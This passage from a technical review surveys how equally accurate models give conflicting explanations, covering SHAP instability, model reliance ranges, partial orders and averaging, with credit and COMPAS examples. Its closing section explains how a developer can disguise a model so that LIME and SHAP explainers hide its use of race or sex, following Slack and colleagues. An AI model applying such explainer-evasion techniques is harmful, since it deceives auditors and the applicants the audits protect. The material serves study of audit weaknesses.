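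Marx and colleagues argue that an ambiguity of 44% means one could produce conflicting explanations for 44% of predictions. The share could be higher, because explanations can conflict even when predictions agree. One of their competing models had the same error rates as the baseline, and its predictions differed from the baseline's on 0.0% of the test set. Yet it gave having at least two prior offences about twice the weight of having at least five, while the baseline gave them about equal weight.

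### Reasons given to 1,000 applicants

Brunet and colleagues measured how much explanations of individual decisions vary, using three public data sets, one each on missed credit card payments, serious loan delinquency and insurance claims. For each data set they built two collections of good models. For the first, they tried 408 combinations of model type and settings with three random seeds each, and kept the best 36 of the 1,224 models. For the second, they trained 100 models with the best combination, changing only the seed.

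They then computed Shapley values for 1,000 applicants under every model and compared the models in pairs. The reference data were either the average applicant or a fixed sample of 100 applicants. They counted a disagreement if the three highest-scoring features, ignoring their order, differed between the two models or had different signs. They counted a contradiction if a feature in either model's top three raised the predicted risk under one model and lowered it under the other. The table gives the average rate of each, in percent, with disagreements first.

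| Reference data | Models compared | Credit card | Loan delinquency | Insurance claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | Best 36 | 83.5 / 46.6 | 66.9 / 6.6 | 78.4 / 19.2 |
| Average applicant | 100 seeds | 72.1 / 7.9 | 54.1 / 3.4 | 48.1 / 0.8 |
| 100 applicants | Best 36 | 79.4 / 36.5 | 59.9 / 11.1 | 76.6 / 13.0 |
| 100 applicants | 100 seeds | 51.1 / 2.3 | 35.6 / 2.4 | 43.4 / 0.2 |

The disagreement rates of 36% to 84% come from a strict measure. If the third and fourth features have nearly equal scores and swap places, that counts as a disagreement, even though the applicant would still see two of the same reasons. Contradictions are more serious, because an applicant could be told that a long credit history hurt the application when an equally good model would have counted it as a strength. When only the seed changed, contradictions affected between 0.2% and 7.9% of comparisons.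 Among the best 36 models, the range was 6.6% to 46.6%. With the top five features instead of the top three, the highest rates rose to 20.1% and 62.7%, respectively.

The difference between the two collections can't be attributed entirely to model type and settings, because the 36 models were also trained on different random splits of the data, whereas the 100 reseeded models all used the same training data. Brunet and colleagues also ranked the models by their scores on different validation sets, so some may have made the top 36 because their validation sets were easy. A lender that retrains every quarter adds new loans each time, so its explanations could well vary more than the reseeding rates suggest.

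The credit card data produced the most disagreement and, in most rows, the most contradiction. In what appears to be the same data set, Caraker and colleagues found 29 pairs of features with correlations above 0.5. Correlations between monthly bill amounts were as high as 0.95. This fits the linear geometry, in which weight can move between correlated features with little loss of accuracy, but three data sets are too few to establish the cause.

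Predictions varied much less than explanations. When the lender accepted half of all applicants, two models disagreed about 4.35% to 12.7% of decisions. Brunet and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty about an applicant's prediction could warn of an unstable explanation. They measured the uncertainty that comes from the choice of model as

$$H\!\left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f_i(x)\right]-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n H[f_i(x)]$$

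where $H$ is entropy, which is highest for a predicted probability of one half. If two models give an applicant default probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, the result is 0.53 bits. If both give 0.5, it is zero, because the models agree that the case is uncertain.

This measure had almost no relationship with agreement between the top five features on the credit card and insurance data, where rank correlations ranged from −0.17 to 0.23. On the loan delinquency data they ranged from −0.34 to −0.58, so more uncertain predictions tended to have less consistent explanations there. A lender therefore has to compare the explanations themselves, because it can't assume that the explanation is stable whenever its models agree on the prediction.

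### The number of good models

The networks that Apicella and colleagues trained with different starting weights, data orders or dropout also show whether the three quantities rise and fall together. The training data included tabular data on spoken letters, handwritten digits and waveforms, and images of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). Apicella and colleagues also trained networks that differed in starting weights, data order and dropout all at once, and repeated the analysis for ten accuracy tolerances from 0.1 to 3 percentage points.

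To compare explanations, they measured what share of the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of features two networks had in common. They used four explainers: plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, occlusion (which covers part of the input and measures the change in output) and layer-wise relevance propagation (which passes the output score backwards through the network). All four gave broadly consistent results. Overlap tended to be low both when everything varied at once and when only the starting weights varied.

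The small Rashomon sets produced by varying the starting weights often had the highest ambiguity. This is surprising because adding a model to a set can introduce new disagreements but cannot remove existing ones, so ambiguity can only rise or stay the same as a set grows.

The image data show a similar pattern. Nearly all the Fashion-MNIST networks qualified as good models even at small tolerances, but ambiguity was typically below 20%. On CIFAR-10, the number of qualifying networks grew more gradually, and ambiguity reached about 50%. Accuracy probably explains part of the difference. The CIFAR-10 networks were wrong about 14% of the time, compared with about 7% for the Fashion-MNIST networks, so they had more room to disagree.

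Changing the starting weights affected attributions less for images than for tabular data. Apicella and colleagues suggest two explanations. The more plausible is that image networks learn similar basic visual features, though they acknowledge that they can't test this with these experiments, because they used one kind of network for tabular data and another for images. They also suggest that chance may contribute, because the top 10% of a CIFAR-10 image contains about 307 values, which makes accidental agreement more likely. But chance can't explain a higher average overlap, because two random selections of 10% share 10% of their members on average, whatever the size of the image.

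### A case where good models mostly agree

Some evidence suggests that conflicting predictions are less of a problem than the COMPAS figures imply. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, a tool Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. They trained simple scoring systems with whole-number weights to replace it and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Their search produced 78 models at a tolerance of one percentage point. On average, two of these models agreed on 91% of people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%.

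Singh and Castillo compare this with a worst case that they derive. If $K$ models have an average error rate of $\bar L$, let $\mu=K\bar L$ be the average number of models that are wrong about a person, and let $\delta$ be the fractional part of $\mu$. The average agreement between two models is then at least

$$1-\frac{\mu(K-\mu)-\delta(1-\delta)}{K(K-1)/2}$$

If $r$ of the $K$ models are wrong about a person, then $r(K-r)$ pairs disagree about that person. The average number of disagreeing pairs per person is highest when errors are spread as evenly as possible over people. The starting models in the search were wrong about 35% of the time on the test set. For 78 models with that error rate, the formula gives a minimum agreement of about 54%, far below the observed 91%.

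But the worst-case agreement is easy to exceed. With many models, it is almost the same as the agreement between models that make their errors independently, which at this error rate is $0.35^2+0.65^2$, or about 55%. Models trained on the same data usually make errors on many of the same people. The result shows that this overlap was large for the RisCanvi data, but even a pool of models with seriously conflicting predictions could easily exceed the worst case.

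The contrast with COMPAS also depends on the measure. If all 78 models made the same prediction for nearly 70% of people, at least one model made a different prediction for the other 30% or so. That share is comparable to an ambiguity of 30%, not so far from the 44% that Marx and colleagues found. The methods also differ. Marx and colleagues searched for a model to reverse each prediction, while Singh and Castillo kept models with similar error rates across demographic groups. Singh and Castillo leave open whether some other acceptable model could reverse a given person's prediction.

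They suggest that their additional requirements may have helped the models agree. The models had to have similar error rates across groups, and none could lower a person's risk score because of an adverse feature. A lender that imposed the second requirement would also prevent some contradictory explanations. If a linear model can never give missed payments a negative weight, retraining can't switch them from counting against an applicant to counting in the applicant's favour, as long as the reference data stay the same.

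The models' weights varied widely even though their predictions agreed. Singh and Castillo take this as evidence that the models rely on different scoring rules. They are probably right, but the variation in raw weights overstates the difference somewhat. Doubling every weight in a scoring system, along with its threshold, leaves all its decisions unchanged, so some of the variation could be due to scale alone.

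### Unstable rankings in 77 data sets

The studies so far cover a handful of data sets each, but Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77, mostly from a standard collection for testing machine-learning methods. They trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each data set and ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value. They called a data set unstable if any two features with a correlation above 0.5 swapped order in more than 10% of the models. By this criterion, 52 of the 77 data sets were unstable (68%, with a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 77%). The share was 35% for data sets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more.

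With 20 models, a pair exceeds the 10% threshold if at least three models rank it in the less common order. If the true rate is exactly 10%, this happens only 32% of the time. Caraker and colleagues also quote a power of about 60%, but that is the power at a true rate of 15%. Because the power is low, they conclude that 68% is a conservative lower bound and that the true share is probably between 75% and 85%.

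This conclusion doesn't account for false alarms. A pair with a true rate of 5% should not count as unstable, but the test flags it 7.5% of the time, and one flagged pair is enough for the whole data set to count as unstable. With 30 such pairs, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 90% if the pairs were independent. Pairs in real data are not independent, so the chance is lower, but data sets with many features may still appear unstable too often. The survey therefore doesn't establish whether 68% is too low or too high.

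The criterion also gives equal weight to every correlated pair. Two features that barely affect the predictions can swap places at the bottom of the ranking and make the data set count as unstable, even though neither would appear in a letter to an applicant. The 68% therefore doesn't measure how likely an explanation is to change in a way that matters. It also doesn't apply equally to every lender, since the LendingClub data had no unstable pairs. The unstable share also depends on the model's settings. It ranged from 50% to 75% on eight representative data sets under three configurations of XGBoost.

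Caraker and colleagues also simulated rejection letters, which are closer to the lender's problem. They generated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated features, such as salary and bonus, and three unrelated ones, then trained 25 models. For 43.2% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason for rejection depended on which model the lender used.

This figure, like ambiguity, grows with the number of models. If each model independently had a 2% chance of giving an applicant an unusual main reason, about 40% of applicants would get such a reason from at least one of the 25 models. The chance that a single retraining changes the letter could therefore be much lower than 43%. The most common swap was between salary and bonus, which would probably matter less to an applicant than a swap between salary and credit history.

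### Separating the model from the explainer

Explanations can also change when the model stays the same. Kernel SHAP usually uses a random sample of reference cases, and another sample gives slightly different scores. This noise is separate from the effect of retraining. Suppose a linear model gives two features a weight of 0.5 each. Both features have variance 1, and an applicant's values are 1 and 0.9 above average. The correct marginal scores are 0.50 and 0.45. With 100 reference cases, each score has a standard error of 0.05. If the features are uncorrelated, a run puts them in the wrong order about 24% of the time.

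At a correlation of 0.95, changing the reference sample reverses the ranking of the two features less than 0.1% of the time, because their sample averages rise and fall together. Correlation therefore makes the ranking more stable when the reference sample changes but less stable when the model changes. If two highly correlated features keep swapping places, retraining is the more likely cause.

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 neural networks on a data set about breast tumours and found that 87% of feature pairs had unstable rankings. As a control, they explained one network 20 times with different samples of 50 reference cases, and only 11% of pairs were unstable. With 200 reference cases, only 4% were. Tumour perimeter and area, which had a correlation of 0.98, swapped order in 40% of the networks but never when the network stayed the same.

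Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of retraining and of the choice of reference cases more systematically in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. They gave each its own random seed and varied one seed while holding the other fixed. They tested five types of model on two data sets with fewer than 1,000 records and two with about 45,000, using 100 reference cases. On the smaller data sets, retraining generally changed explanations more than the choice of reference cases did, while on the larger ones it changed them less.

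This doesn't necessarily conflict with the breast tumour experiment. That data set is small, and Caraker and colleagues averaged each feature's score over many cases, which cancels much of the noise. Hwang and colleagues examined explanations of single predictions, without such averaging. More training data may also make the models more alike without reducing the noise from using 100 reference cases. According to Apicella and colleagues, Poiret and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations from equally good models tend to become more consistent as the training data grows.

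For rejection letters, the noise in single explanations matters most. Hwang and colleagues describe an applicant whom a model confidently rejected. In one run of Kernel SHAP, the main reasons were the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In another run on the same model, they were savings, the checking account and credit history. The case was chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the reasons change completely, but Hwang and colleagues found substantial variation even for confident predictions.

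They also warn that explanations with similar numerical values can still rank features very differently, and that a more stable method is not necessarily more accurate. Replacing the reference cases with a few cluster averages made repeated runs more consistent, but the results could differ sharply from those based on the full training data. The lender could make its letters reproducible by always using the same 100 reference cases, but a different 100 would still have given some applicants different reasons. The split between the two sources is approximate because Hwang and colleagues could not fully control the random choice of feature subsets within Kernel SHAP.

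Sampling noise shrinks with more computation, but disagreement between explainers does not. Krishna and colleagues named this the "disagreement problem" in 2022. The choice of explainer also affects how unstable a model's explanations appear after retraining. On the breast tumour data, Caraker and colleagues found that 41% of feature pairs were unstable under TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for tree models, and 91% under permutation importance.

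They point out that 97% of the pairs that were unstable under TreeSHAP were also unstable under permutation importance. This is weak evidence of a common cause, since 91% would be expected by chance. The correlation of 0.46 between the two sets of swap rates is better evidence. The reference data have a similar effect in Brunet and colleagues' experiments. For reseeded models on the credit card data, the top-three disagreement rate was 72.1% with the average applicant as the reference and 51.1% with the sample of 100.

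The choice of test cases can add more variation. When Caraker and colleagues used a new test set for each model trained on the breast tumour data, 37% of feature pairs were unstable, compared with 23% when they used one fixed test set.

The accuracy tolerance affects some measures more than others. Raising it can never reduce ambiguity, because every model that already qualified still does. Average overlap between pairs of models can rise or fall, and on the image data of Apicella and colleagues it hardly changed across the whole range of tolerances. A statement that "30% of explanations change" therefore means little unless it specifies the tolerance and whether the figure is an average over pairs of models or counts any disagreement within a group.

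A lender can run a version of these tests on its own data. It would train perhaps 20 models with different seeds and explain their predictions for the same applicants, using the same explainer and reference cases so that any change in the explanations comes from the model. It would then explain the deployed model's predictions 20 times with different reference cases. If most of the variation comes from the reference cases, a larger reference sample should help. If most of it comes from retraining, better estimates of one model's scores will not make the next model's explanations the same.

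## What can be said about all the good models at once

A lender whose explanations change with each retraining can describe the whole Rashomon set instead of one model. It can report the least and the most that any good model relies on a feature, list the statements that hold for all the good models, or average their attributions. Each kind of report supports different audit claims, and the average is the easiest to misread.

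### The range of reliance on a feature

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, start with a version of permutation importance for one model. They divide the model's expected loss after shuffling a feature by its original loss:

$$MR(f)=\frac{e_{\text{switch}}(f)}{e_{\text{orig}}(f)}$$

They call this ratio model reliance. It is 1 if shuffling makes no difference and 2 if shuffling doubles the loss. Several features, such as race and sex, can be shuffled together as a group. Model class reliance is the lowest and highest model reliance in the Rashomon set:

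$$\Bigl[\min_{f\in\mathcal R(\varepsilon)}MR(f),\ \max_{f\in\mathcal R(\varepsilon)}MR(f)\Bigr]$$

To identify the good models, an analyst needs a data set, a class of models, a loss and a tolerance. Fisher and colleagues measure the tolerance from the loss of a reference model that the analyst fixes in advance, because nobody knows which model in the class is truly the best.

The linear example with two features shows how the range behaves. If $c_1$ is the covariance between feature 1 and the outcome, the reliance of a linear model on that feature is

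$$MR(f)=1+\frac{2\beta_1(c_1-r\beta_2)}{L(f)}$$

With best coefficients of (0.5, 0.5), a minimum loss of 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, the best model's reliance on feature 1 is 1.5 at every correlation between the features. An analyst who looked only at that model would therefore miss that the range of reliance across all the good models widens as the correlation rises. The range is 1.40 to 1.59 when the features are uncorrelated, 1.07 to 2.29 at a correlation of 0.95, and 1.00 to 3.87 at 0.99.

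Shuffling creates off-data inputs, as marginal SHAP does. Fisher and colleagues therefore also define a conditional version, which shuffles a feature only among cases that match on all the other features. At a correlation of 0.95, the conditional range in the example is just 1.02 to 1.08, because feature 1 adds little information beyond feature 2. The conditional version is harder to estimate, since exact matches are rare when features are numerous or continuous.

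Finding the range means searching a set that usually contains infinitely many models. Fisher and colleagues turn this search into a series of more ordinary minimization problems. For a number $\gamma$, let $h$ be the lowest value of $\gamma\,e_{\text{orig}}+e_{\text{switch}}$ that any model in the class achieves. Every model then satisfies $e_{\text{switch}}\ge h-\gamma\,e_{\text{orig}}$. If $h$ is not negative, dividing by $e_{\text{orig}}$ shows that every model with a loss of at most $\ell$ has

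$$MR(f)\ \ge\ \frac{h}{\ell}-\gamma$$

Each such $\gamma$ gives a valid lower bound, and a binary search finds the tightest one. A similar procedure gives the upper bound. The lower bound is often no harder to compute than fitting a model to an enlarged, reweighted data set. The upper bound is harder because it requires searching for models that do well on the real data and badly on the shuffled data, and that problem may have many local solutions. Both bounds are manageable for linear and kernel regressions with squared error.

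### How much could COMPAS rely on race and sex?

COMPAS is a proprietary tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending for US courts. Fisher and colleagues could not inspect it, so they trained models to predict its score for violent reoffending from public records of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They used 500 defendants to set up a flexible class of kernel regressions and a reference model, and computed the ranges on the other 2,873. The tolerance was 10% of the cross-validated loss.

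| Features shuffled | Reference model | Range over good models | 95% bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, prior offences, felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

At least one good model predicts the COMPAS scores without relying on race and sex, and shuffling these two features raises no good model's loss by more than 56%. Shuffling the other three features raises every good model's loss by more than that. Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play between no role and a modest role in the COMPAS score. "Modest" understates the upper end of the range, since a model whose loss rises by 56% when race and sex are shuffled makes real use of them.

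These results describe the kernel regressions. To apply them to COMPAS, Fisher and colleagues assume that at least one good model in the class relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them, or on proxies for them missing from the data set. They make the same assumption for the other three features. These assumptions are weaker than assuming that COMPAS itself belongs to the class, but an outsider can't check them.

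COMPAS predicts its own score without error, so its original loss is zero and its model reliance is undefined. It therefore makes more sense to apply the assumption to the average COMPAS score of defendants who share the same five recorded features. The range then limits how much that average depends on race and sex, but it gives little information about inputs that the public records leave out.

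Fisher and colleagues tested a similar assumption in simulations, using linear models to estimate how much a curved relationship relied on each feature. Their intervals were reliable up to moderate curvature and failed beyond it, mostly because no good linear model had the correct reliance. Larger samples generally made these failures worse, because the intervals narrowed without becoming more accurate. The choice of class also affects the upper figure of 3.61, which is the highest reliance of any model in the class, good or bad, because the limits on the models' complexity rule out higher values. COMPAS may therefore rely on age, prior offences and the type of charge more than the range suggests.

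An upper end close to 1 would give the lender good evidence for claim 3, that no model from the training procedure relies on the feature. The upper end covers every good model in the class, whichever algorithm or seed produces it, including the deployed model if it is in the set. But model reliance is an average over all cases. If shuffling sex raised the loss by half for 1% of applicants and changed nothing for the rest, reliance would be only about 1.005. A high upper end shows that some good model relies on the feature, but it is no evidence against the deployed model, whose reliance the lender can measure directly.

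### Statements on which every good model agrees

A range describes one feature or group of features at a time, whereas a rejection letter has to compare features for one applicant. *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) keeps a statement about an applicant's attributions only if it holds for every model in the Rashomon set. The method first keeps the features whose attribution has the same sign in every model. It then ranks one of these features above another only if that order holds in every model. Other pairs stay unranked, so the result is a partial order. In terms of the impossibility theorem, this gives up completeness.

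Suppose the lender scores creditworthiness with a linear model of four features, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Income and tax paid have a correlation of 0.95, and all other pairs are uncorrelated. The applicant is one standard deviation above average on every feature, so each feature's marginal SHAP score equals its coefficient. The tolerance is again 0.01.

| Feature | Score in the best model | Range over good models |
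|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.82 |
| Tax paid | 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.82 |
| Years in current job | 0.15 | 0.05 to 0.25 |
| Number of bank accounts | 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.15 |

The number of bank accounts is left out of the ranking because it helps the applicant in some good models and hurts the applicant in others. Income and tax paid are not ranked relative to each other because which one matters more depends on the model.

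Income and years in the job are less straightforward. Their ranges overlap, since one good model gives income only 0.18 and another gives years in the job 0.25. But a single model would have to combine a low score for income with a high score for years in the job to reverse their order, and no good model goes far enough in both directions. Laberge and colleagues show that for linear models, the lowest and highest values of any weighted sum of coefficients $a^\top\beta$ over the Rashomon set are

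$$a^\top\hat\beta\ \pm\ \sqrt{\varepsilon\,a^\top\Sigma^{-1}a}$$

where $\hat\beta$ holds the best coefficients and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features. For income minus years in the job, this gives 0.35 ± 0.336, which stays just above zero. Every good model therefore ranks income above years in the job, and by symmetry the same holds for tax paid. The lender can tell the applicant that income and tax paid both counted for more than years in the job, but not which of the two counted most.

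Laberge and colleagues found the same pattern in five neural networks trained on artificial data, in which two features were equally important by design. Four networks ranked the second feature higher, but the fifth, which was the second most accurate, ranked the first higher. Averaging the networks' scores or ranks would put the second feature ahead, whereas the partial order correctly leaves the two unranked.

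If every model must agree, one disagreeing model among 1,000 is enough to remove a statement. Laberge and colleagues defend this strictness because that model is also good by the analyst's own standard. They add that a majority rule can produce circular rankings, which cannot happen when every model must agree. For example, if three models rank three features as ABC, BCA and CAB, two of them rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A.

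Requiring all the good models to agree removes many statements, and a larger tolerance removes more. In an experiment with random forests on census data, Laberge and colleagues chose a tolerance that kept about 54% of the statements a single model would have supported. They acknowledge that they have no principled way to set the tolerance.

They also applied the method to kernel regressions that predicted COMPAS's general recidivism score. They compared a 22-year-old Black man with no prior offences, whom COMPAS scored 6 out of 10, with a 54-year-old white man with three prior offences, whom it scored 3. The best regression attributed part of the difference to race, but some models within 2% of the lowest penalized loss gave race the opposite sign. In all the good models, age raised the younger man's score and mattered more than any other feature.

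Some good models explain the gap partly by race and others don't, and the data cannot show which of them COMPAS resembles, so their disagreement about race doesn't clear COMPAS. Laberge and colleagues also caution that their regressions used seven features, while COMPAS uses 137 factors.

Laberge and colleagues are less careful about the census experiment, in which the forests predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They trained 1,000 decision trees and considered every forest made of at least 798 of them. The lowest SHAP score that any of these forests can give a feature is the average of its 798 lowest scores from single trees, so sorting the single-tree scores gives the whole range. One woman earned more than $50,000, but every forest gave her a low chance of doing so. Her gender scored close to zero in all of them. Laberge and colleagues suggest that if she sued a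 company, it could argue in court that there was no chance any of its models relied on gender.

That argument would be weak. Any two of these forests share at least 596 trees, so they are similar, and they make up only part of the Rashomon set. The finding also concerns only one person. The data also include a field for family relationship, with values such as "husband" and "wife," which can reveal a person's gender even if the gender field scores zero.

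Agreement is most useful for claim 1, that the model used a certain feature in a certain decision. If every good model ranks income above years in the job for an applicant, the deployed model does too, and so will any model the lender retrains on the same data that stays within the tolerance. Where the good models disagree, the lack of a shared statement is not evidence for any claim. For example, the lender cannot use their disagreement about the sign of sex's attribution as a reason to leave sex out of its report to the supervisor.

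### Averaging over models

Caraker and colleagues propose a method of averaging called DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP). In the simplest version, the lender trains $M$ models that differ only in their random seeds, computes each feature's average absolute SHAP value in each model, and then averages these values over the models. The output is one importance ranking, which may contain ties. For example, two features that are interchangeable in the data tie if each dominates in half of the models.

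The number of models required depends on how clearly two features differ. As with a single model, the chance of putting them in the wrong order depends on the average gap $\mu$ between their scores and its standard deviation $\sigma$ across training runs. Averaging over $M$ models divides $\sigma$ by $\sqrt M$, so the chance is about $\Phi(-|\mu|\sqrt M/\sigma)$. To keep this below 5%, $|\mu|\sqrt M/\sigma$ must be at least 1.645, which gives

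$$M\ \ge\ 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu^2}$$

If the gap is half a standard deviation, 11 models are enough. If it is 0.15 standard deviations, as Caraker and colleagues estimate for the perimeter and area of breast tumours, the lender would need about 120.

They suggest estimating $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from a pilot run of five models, which is too few for the pairs that matter most. The estimated gap then has a standard error of about 0.45 standard deviations, so a pair that needs 120 models can easily look like one that needs 11.

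Tests of DASH show that it makes rankings more stable, but by less than its paper claims. In simulations with correlated features, rankings based on single models flipped 16% to 19% of the time, compared with 3% to 4% for averages over 25 models. Caraker and colleagues promise a rate below 1% with 25 models in their executive summary. The order of tumour perimeter and area still flipped 29.8% of the time when they averaged over 25 models. They report no flips with 50 models, but their own formula implies that an average over 50 would still have the wrong order about 14% of the time. The flips may have stopped because they had only 50 models to draw on, which would make every average over 50 identical.

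Caraker and colleagues also prove that no unbiased method is more stable than DASH for a given number of models. The proof uses a variance bound that holds for normally distributed scores. If a few models produce extreme scores, the median can be more stable than the average, and a single corrupted model can shift the average by any amount.

Exact ties almost never occur, because two averages nearly always differ slightly by chance. Caraker and colleagues therefore treat two features as tied if the average gap is less than 1.96 times its standard error. A tie can then mean that the features are equally important, or just that the lender trained too few models to detect a difference. A true gap of half a standard deviation is typically about 1.1 standard errors with five models and 2.5 with 25, so the same two features would usually tie in the smaller study but not in the larger one.

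### What the average describes

DASH leaves the deployed model unchanged. Caraker and colleagues present this as an advantage because the lender can keep its predictions, but it also means that the ranking describes a population of models, only one of which is deployed. In the linear example at a correlation of 0.95, DASH would report the two features as tied even if the deployed model gave them weights of 0.82 and 0.18. A rejection letter based on the average could therefore give an applicant reasons that had little to do with the decision.

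The lender could solve this by deploying all $M$ models and averaging their predictions. The SHAP scores of an averaged model are the averages of the individual models' scores, so the explanation would match the system that made the decision. But the lender would have to average the scores with their signs, while DASH averages absolute values. If one model gives a feature a coefficient of 0.5 and another gives it −0.3, the average absolute coefficient is 0.4, but the combined model's coefficient is 0.1.

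An average is also poor evidence for claim 3 because it can obscure a single model that relies on sex. If one model in 20 gave sex a score of 0.4 and the other 19 gave it zero, the average would be only 0.02.

*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2026) shows that average attributions can be very misleading when the models differ in their settings as well as their seeds. In genomics, researchers often train classifiers with many settings, average the attributions and publish the highest-scoring genes as a biological finding. Bensmail trained 10,000 logistic regressions to distinguish tumours from normal tissue, using 100 regularization strengths on each of 100 data splits. Accuracy averaged about 98.4% and differed by only 0.21 percentage points between the most strongly and most weakly regularized models.

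The strongly and weakly regularized models relied on different genes, however. HMGCS2 was among the top 50 genes in 73 of the 100 splits for strongly regularized models and in none for weakly regularized ones. CCK was among the top 50 in 2 splits for strongly regularized models and in 87 for weakly regularized ones. This is probably because a strong penalty pushes each coefficient towards the gene's own correlation with the outcome, while a weak penalty gives more weight to what a gene adds to the others.

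Bensmail then simulated researchers who each tried a grid of regularization strengths, averaged the attributions and reported the top 50 genes. On average, the reported list shared 41 genes with the most similar single model. But the centre of the grid largely determined which model that was, with a rank correlation of 0.92 across 350 simulated researchers. HMGCS2 appeared in none of 50 reports based on a conventional grid. Such a grid recovered about 3 of the 11 genes that only the most strongly regularized models ranked highly, while a grid centred on those models recovered about 9. A researcher could not have used the accuracy figures to decide which grid to use.

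The averages also mixed explanations. For 43 of 50 simulated researchers, the averaged list combined genes from both ends of the range more fully than any of their own models did.

In a second experiment, Bensmail reconstructed a published workflow for finding biomarkers and refitted it on 20 resamples of its patients. Even the model most similar to the averaged list contained only 23 of its 50 genes, and no gene on the list appeared in all 20 models. The models still disagreed when Bensmail computed the explanations on the same patients each time, so the disagreement came from the models rather than from the choice of patients to explain.

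Bensmail did not test DASH, and the objection only partly applies to it. A lender that varies only the seed has no grid of settings to choose badly, although its result still depends on the setting it fixed. The fuller version of DASH varies the settings to get more diverse models, so the choice of settings can affect the ranking. In either version, the lender can run Bensmail's check by counting how many of the reported features appear together in any one model and checking whether that model is the one it deployed.

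### Sampling when the set is too large to search

Exact ranges and partial orders are available for only a few kinds of model. Fisher and colleagues describe computing model class reliance for neural networks as an open problem, and Laberge and colleagues suspect that the Rashomon set of a neural network is too large to estimate realistically. An auditor of a neural network therefore has to work with a sample of good models.

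The simplest method is to train many networks and keep those within the tolerance, as Apicella and colleagues did, but each one requires a full training run. It takes less computation to make small random changes to the weights of one trained network and keep the versions whose loss remains low enough, but these tend to resemble the original. An auditor interested in one feature can instead train a network to keep its loss within the tolerance while relying on that feature as much, or as little, as possible.

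Whichever method the auditor uses, the sampled range can be too narrow but not too wide, apart from errors in measuring loss and reliance. As Fisher and colleagues note, each good model shows that the range reaches at least as far as that model's reliance. Good models the auditor didn't find may extend it further. A partial order based on a sample can also include statements that an unsampled good model would contradict. Both errors make the models look more consistent than they are.

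The gap can be large even for a simple model. Suppose the lender trains 20 models in the linear example at a correlation of 0.95, each on a fresh sample of 10,000 loans. The first coefficient has a standard error of 0.032, so across the 20 models it would typically range from about 0.44 to 0.56. That is less than a fifth as wide as the true range of 0.18 to 0.82. Training a thousand models would widen the range only to about 0.40 to 0.60.

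As networks grow, random changes to the weights reveal less of the range of scores that a feature can have among the good models. Near a minimum of the loss, these models form roughly an ellipsoid with one dimension for each weight. If a feature's score is a linear function of $d$ weights, and the auditor could draw models uniformly from the ellipsoid, the standard deviation of the score would be $1/\sqrt{d+2}$ of half the range. With 10,000 weights that is 1%, so even a thousand draws would typically cover only about 3% of the range. A search can cover much more because it moves the weights in the direction that changes the score.

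The narrower sample is still the right one for some purposes. If the lender will keep retraining in the same way, claim 3 concerns the models that its procedure produces, and ordinary retraining samples those models. If 20 independently retrained models all pass an audit, the lender can be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of such models would fail it. To lower that limit to 1%, the lender would need about 300 models, all of which pass.

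This reasoning fails if the developer picks the model instead of accepting the one the training procedure returns. A developer who wants a good model that relies on the sensitive feature can search for one that ordinary retraining would almost never produce. The supervisor then needs the full range, and a developer who supplies a sampled range can make it look narrower by searching less.

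## How a model can mislead explainers that use artificial inputs

A developer can hide a model's use of sex by building the model so that the explainer reports the wrong features, which is more direct than limiting the search for good models. Perturbation explainers such as LIME and Kernel SHAP score features largely from the model's outputs on artificial inputs unlike the real data. Those outputs don't decide any loans or affect measured accuracy, so they can differ from the model's behaviour in use without anyone noticing.

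### Real inputs fix the total, artificial inputs fix the split

With ten features, an exact marginal SHAP calculation covers 1,024 subsets. The full subset gives the application itself, and the empty subset gives the reference cases, which are real if the analyst drew them from the data. The other 1,022 mix the applicant's values with those of a reference case.

The model's behaviour on real inputs therefore fixes the total of the scores, $f(x)-v(\varnothing)$, but how that total is divided among the features depends on the mixed inputs. If all the mixed inputs were recognizably artificial, a model could in principle produce any division for this applicant without changing its decision on any real input. In practice some mixed inputs look real, especially when the features are only weakly correlated, which limits how far a disguised model can shift the scores. LIME's scores are less constrained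 because they have no fixed total.

Off-data inputs can also distort explanations of models that were not built to mislead. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) trained outlier detectors on synthetic data with 20 features. The outliers broke the usual correlations in their first five features, so those features should have received the highest scores. The detectors classified every case correctly, but marginal SHAP got the top five wrong for about a quarter of outliers when the data had little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Marginal SHAP had created new outliers by mixing values from different cases. Conditional SHAP made far fewer errors.

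### Models that decided by race or sex alone

Slack and colleagues first demonstrated how to disguise a model deliberately. They started with models that each used only one sensitive feature. The models classified COMPAS defendants by race, 1,994 US communities by their share of white residents, and 1,000 German loan applicants by sex. The disguised versions were meant to keep using that feature on real cases, but they used an irrelevant feature on inputs that looked artificial.

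The table shows how often the sensitive feature no longer ranked first in the explanations of held-out cases. In the LIME tests, the irrelevant feature ranked first instead. The last column shows how often the models disguised for SHAP made the same decision as the original.

| Data set | Lost first place, LIME | Lost first place, SHAP | Same decisions, SHAP tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
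| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

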